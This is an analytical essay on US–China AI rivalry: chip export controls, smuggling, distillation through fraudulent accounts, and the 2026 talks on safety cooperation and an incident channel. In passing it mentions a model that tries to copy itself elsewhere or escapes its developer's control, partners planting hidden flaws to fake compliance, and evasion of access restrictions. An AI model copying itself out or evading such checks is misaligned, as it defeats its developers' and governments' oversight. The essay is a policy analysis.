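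The best-known reply is that scarcity made China efficient. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that by limiting access to advanced chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. Allen accepted that the limits had steered DeepSeek towards methods that suited the H800. But he gave three reasons for rejecting the larger claim:

- AI companies everywhere were already trying to use less computing power, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before any controls existed.
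- The right comparison is with what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips, and he thought it possible that China would have been ahead by then.
- Nvidia could not meet demand, so every chip sold to China would have been one fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly American ones.

The last reason is the easiest to check and probably the strongest, at least while chips are in short supply. The comparison with an imaginary China with unlimited chips can't be tested, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, offers some support for it. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an obvious interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he would have had little reason to complain about them if they had helped him.

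By December 2025 Allen was putting more weight on the controls' mixed record. He still called computing power almost certainly the largest American advantage, but he told the senators that controls on chips and chipmaking had helped Chinese firms at some times and hindered them at others. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to replace American equipment. No significant controls applied to YMTC then, but it feared future ones. Allen answered that wanting self-sufficiency is different from achieving it. China had also come to dominate solar panels without facing any American export controls, so selling freely did not guarantee that it would stay dependent. He gave no new estimate of the American lead.

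Neither the report nor the testimony takes a position on safety cooperation with China, though Allen told the senators he had taken part in government talks with China and the PLA about AI while at the Pentagon.

### How capability reached China

DeepSeek is a poor example for opponents of joint research. Allen found that its technical staff seemed to have trained almost entirely in China, not at Western universities or companies. He also reports that Liang visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including OpenAI employees. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning model so cheaply because hints about which approaches had failed leaked through party conversations. If he is right, knowing what not to try is as valuable as the hawks suppose, but the hints would have passed between people who had no joint project.

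Published papers helped both countries. DeepSeek's papers described nearly all its innovations in detail. American firms adopted them and could run them on far more chips.

The Select Committee's April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, describes the other routes more fully. The examples below come from it.

| Route | Example | Main obstacle by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | Reports that over 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips could go to leading Chinese firms | Case-by-case export licences |
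| Smuggling | Servers worth $2.5 billion, according to a March 2026 indictment | Criminal prosecution |
| Rented computing power | ByteDance's reported deployment of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia | A new licensing rule |
| Distillation | Over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts | AI companies' own account checks |
| Theft by employees | More than 1,000 files taken by a Google engineer | Criminal prosecution |

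None of the report's eight findings concerns joint research, partly because the committee set out to study tools, chips and models. The omission therefore does not prove that joint research is harmless. But the committee concluded that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported equipment, foreign chips and copied model capabilities. If so, a co-author could not supply most of what China needs from America.

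The hawks disagree about renting computing power to Chinese companies. The Commission had suggested permitting some of it, presumably because a supplier can cut off a remote customer but can't take back a chip it has sold. The Select Committee wanted to ban it and complained that there were no restrictions. But since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

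Distillation is harder to control because no hardware crosses a border. A company only has to send the stronger model many questions and collect the answers. American developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. An early sign that DeepSeek had used distillation was that its model often identified itself as ChatGPT when asked what it was. In February 2026 OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Allen had already called the evidence of distillation quite strong, so this conclusion qualifies his account of DeepSeek but doesn't overturn it.

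Specialists disagree about how much distillation helps. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a stronger model's answers do not always improve the weaker one. Large-scale distillation also takes a lot of computing power, so it only partly makes up for missing chips. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

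The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), whose researchers consider the present defences inadequate. Helen Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee that month, warned against focusing only on distillation, because Chinese companies can also get American secrets through hacking and insiders. She added that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that governments need.

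### The gap in December 2026

In December 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the leading model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That fits Allen's forecast, which was easy to meet because he had said only that the lead would not exceed a year or two.

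His expectation that controls would have more effect over time has held up less well. In March 2025 he judged DeepSeek's models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which implies a lag of roughly half a year when R1 came out. The two estimates use different methods, so the narrowing may not be real, but there is no sign of a widening gap. Washington also did not apply the strict controls he had in mind. It began licensing H200 sales to China in January 2026, smuggling continued, and Chinese firms could rent restricted chips abroad until November. Defenders of controls can fairly say that nobody has tried them properly, though critics can reply that four years of loopholes are good evidence of how such controls work in practice.

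Raschka's figure compares benchmark scores of public models, so it also leaves out what American companies keep for internal use and how many customers each country's companies can serve. Allen thought computing power would matter a great deal for serving customers, and DeepSeek did have to stop accepting new users in early 2025, probably because it had too few chips.

The case for joint research depends largely on why the gap is small. If Chinese laboratories have caught up mainly through their own work, an American partner has less to give away and more to learn. If they caught up by copying American models, they may be weaker at original research than their scores suggest, and a collaborator's unpublished knowledge would be more useful to them. The new rule on rented chips may help show how much they depend on access to American hardware. Unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times said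 Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

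## Joint safety research and the US–China talks of 2026

The case against cooperation is hardest to make on safety, because neither government wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made that case in *Cooperate or Compete?*, published by Force Distance Times in March 2024. The Biden administration had recently hinted that it would work with China on AI safety. De la Bruyère and Picarsic accept that countries can cooperate well against shared dangers, citing the treaty banning landmines, but they object to China as a partner.

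### The charge of bad faith

De la Bruyère and Picarsic's main precedent is the 2006 US–China technology agreement that put Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor at the core of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole designs and other data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. The two also accuse Beijing of withholding information about COVID-19, building coal plants despite its climate pledges, and helping North Korea evade sanctions that China had voted for.

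They predict that Beijing will offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for looser limits on its access to American technology and data. In their view, it will then sign agreements that hold American companies back, break those agreements, and demand more concessions for complying in future. They conclude that cooperation should be "earned, not assumed".

In the Westinghouse case, a Chinese partner did become a rival. But that was a commercial deal for a complete reactor design, which transfers far more technical knowledge than a discussion of safety does. De la Bruyère and Picarsic are also writing about cooperation between governments and do not discuss papers that university researchers write together.

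### Geneva and "chips for safety"

A partial test of the prediction came soon after, in May 2024, when the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

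Beijing did want what de la Bruyère and Picarsic had predicted, but it didn't get it. Singer reports that the United States rejected "chips for safety", a deal to ease controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. He thinks the United States should reject such a deal again. The Geneva channel achieved little and did not continue after the change of administration. The closest follow-up came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

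The evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), chip controls were absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less need for relief as it pursued self-sufficiency. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that officials kept them out of the September talks too. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), loosening the controls was still among Xi's top requests for his visit to Washington that week. Washington did start licensing H200 sales, but it did so four months before the two leaders agreed to hold AI talks, so it can hardly have granted the licences in exchange for safety cooperation.

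The other half of the prediction, that China would break whatever it signed, remains untested because the Lima understanding is a statement of principle with no way to check whether either side is keeping it.

### Why safety research can leak capability

Hawks can also object on technical grounds, because much safety research is dual-use, meaning it can make a model more capable as well as safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get better ratings. The model learns not to give dangerous advice if raters mark it down, but the same procedure also makes a better product if they reward clear and useful answers. RAND points out that the method could instil Communist Party ideology just as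 well as values that Americans support.

RAND also describes less direct routes. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be reused as training for them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. Even a pure safety improvement might encourage the PLA to put AI into weapons it would otherwise have considered too unreliable.

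These are possible leaks, and RAND does not report one from any joint project. Developers had also published the feedback technique years earlier, so a Chinese laboratory needed no American partner to learn it. The argument is therefore about techniques that nobody has published yet. RAND concedes that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these things themselves, but says that a lead of even a few months could matter. Raschka estimated the American lead at only about three months. A lead that short makes each month more valuable to the Americans, but also makes it less likely that they know much that their Chinese colleagues don't.

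RAND itself advises continuing the talks but favouring nontechnical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. Americans might learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

### Which safety research is least risky

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Its co-authors include Singer and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper assesses four areas of research for four dangers. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or let a partner do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw.

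| Area | Example | Main danger | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | The work confirms claims already made, and outsiders can search openly developed tools for flaws |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to suit their own companies | Both sides write down what they already know |
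| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build something harmful | Some shared software reveals little, and partners can more easily see what the other is doing |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack | Testing methods improve the model or reveal secrets | Partners can choose less sensitive subjects, such as bias |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't rule out the others. Verification is easier because confirming a claim usually requires less knowledge than making a discovery. For example, checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset is a yes-or-no question, which takes less knowledge to answer than finding out what data the model was trained on. They compare this kind of check to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries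 fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Evaluation methods are riskier to share because a good tester tries to draw out everything a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. Anyone who shared that technique as a testing method would also have shared a way to improve models.

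Bucknall and colleagues base this ranking on the nature of each kind of work and on historical cases, and they don't trace what either side learned from any project. They find that China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Like the Select Committee's investigations of joint papers, a count of co-authors can't show what leaked. The ranking is a sensible guide to which kinds of work are likely to carry less risk, but nobody has shown how low that risk is.

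If Beijing habitually cheats, as the hawks argue, Washington needs better verification methods to catch it. A hawk could answer that Americans can develop those methods alone, and they probably can develop some of them. The argument for developing them jointly is that each country will trust a method more if its own scientists helped build it.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests in the Joint Verification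 Experiment.

RAND reports that American officials refused to share the locks with Pakistan, fearing that better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to launch-ready. A lack of earlier contact between experts also hindered cooperation with both Pakistan and China. RAND sees this as a reason to start talking before an agreement becomes urgent.

The precedent supports choosing carefully what to share and with whom, which hawks and their critics can both accept. It fits AI imperfectly because reinforcement learning from human feedback, unlike a lock on a warhead, makes the technology it controls more useful. A method for confirming how much compute a country has used is much more like the lock in this respect.

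### Standing and the writing of rules

De la Bruyère and Picarsic also argue that cooperation lends China legitimacy. They say Beijing would use it to shape global AI norms and standards in ways that favour its own companies and permit its human rights abuses. They give no example from AI and do not explain how American participation would win over otherwise unpersuaded countries.

Bucknall and colleagues supply a little of the missing evidence. World trade rules require countries to use international standards, and Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after largely pushing those standards through themselves. But Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse "more the exception than the rule" and say the most influential standards bodies still work well.

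In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Roytburg, it began with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. In September Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls.

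The organisation is evidence that Beijing wants to shape the rules and can gather support for its view of export controls. But Beijing did so without American participation, which suggests that China doesn't need Washington's approval to gain standing. A body with 29 members can't by itself bind American companies or the countries that buy from them, so the obvious reply to the hawks, that staying away leaves China to write the rules, also needs more evidence. Xi's September visit to the White House is a better example for the hawks. He spoke there of keeping AI "always under human control" while Trump was publicly rejecting new limits. Roytburg thinks this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. A government can use a state visit that way, but it is unlikely to get the same benefit from a joint paper on verification.

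### The May summit and the senators

The 2026 talks followed the April release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that he also said it was "of utmost importance" for America to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

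Senators' views on the talks did not follow party lines. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that he saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks because he wanted some kind of international agreement on limits. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the talks but wanted details.

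All three were discussing official talks. Blumenthal didn't say how theft would occur, and it is hard to see what anyone could steal from a conversation about keeping models away from criminals. His worry would be more justified if the talks led to joint testing, because a partner might then want access to a model. Semafor also noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

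Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Bessent and four other senior officials on 13 May (the full letter is in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He called it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI in Beijing but rejected a "grand bargain" or anything like arms control, arguing that China had a long history of breaking commitments and that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He also wrote that America must be the first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research, and that scientists might not yet know how to keep powerful systems under control.

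Banks proposed a test for choosing topics. If a policy would serve American security even when America adopted it alone and China cheated, it is worth asking China to adopt it too. Incident reporting passes easily, since Washington would want its own companies to report a stolen model or one that tried to copy itself elsewhere. A halt to training would probably fail, because America would fall behind if China cheated.

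The test is a good way to find safe subjects, but it excludes every agreement that is worth having only if both sides keep it. Most arms control agreements are of this kind, and they depend on verification. Banks treats the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to attempt an agreement. It could equally be a reason to fund research on monitoring, but his letter doesn't mention joint research.

Other former officials thought talks were useful even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said such talks showed Washington where Chinese AI was heading and where it was vulnerable, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). This is a hawkish argument for talking, although Chinese officials can presumably learn about America in the same way.

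### The September dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under Trump. On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred term for AI, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. Beijing's statement the next day was almost identical but said "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

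The channel is modest, and as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some Democrats wanted much more, and Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues had urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing and testing the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

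Nothing the governments announced in September involves joint research. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control needn't reveal how the developer built it. Testing could bring the talks closer to research. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release. Singer had suggested in May that the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. He would not let them share either specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. That seems a workable boundary, but officials would need technical advice to know when a conversation was about to cross it.

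### Chip controls alongside cooperation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports both chip controls and safety cooperation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks could keep up. It also urged the American government to refuse China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them (as reported in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). But he added that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China" (as reported in ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). The two positions are consistent if controls preserve the American lead, because American companies can then slow down without China overtaking them. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

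China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed on the incident channel with the controls still in place. Beijing was therefore willing to make at least a small safety agreement without getting chips first, though a worldwide slowdown would require far more from it.

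### A shared laboratory

The idea furthest from the hawks' position is a laboratory that Americans and Chinese would run together. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a limited form of it, an "international research cluster" in which partner states, which they don't specify, would jointly build and maintain computers for safety research. The cluster could run safety experiments that need more computing power than academics can usually get, and the partners could also use it to test verification methods. Bucknall and colleagues model it on the physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station.

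They nevertheless place shared infrastructure among the harder areas for cooperation, because a powerful computer can train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. Pooling resources also doesn't guarantee efficiency. ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. Under export controls, the US government would also have to license advanced chips for a cluster in China and might have to license remote use by Chinese companies.

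Microsoft opened a similar research laboratory in China on its own in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory gave Americans a major discovery and China's industry experienced people. But one American company controlled it and opened it when China was far behind, so it is a poor guide to what two near-equal rivals would each take from a shared one.
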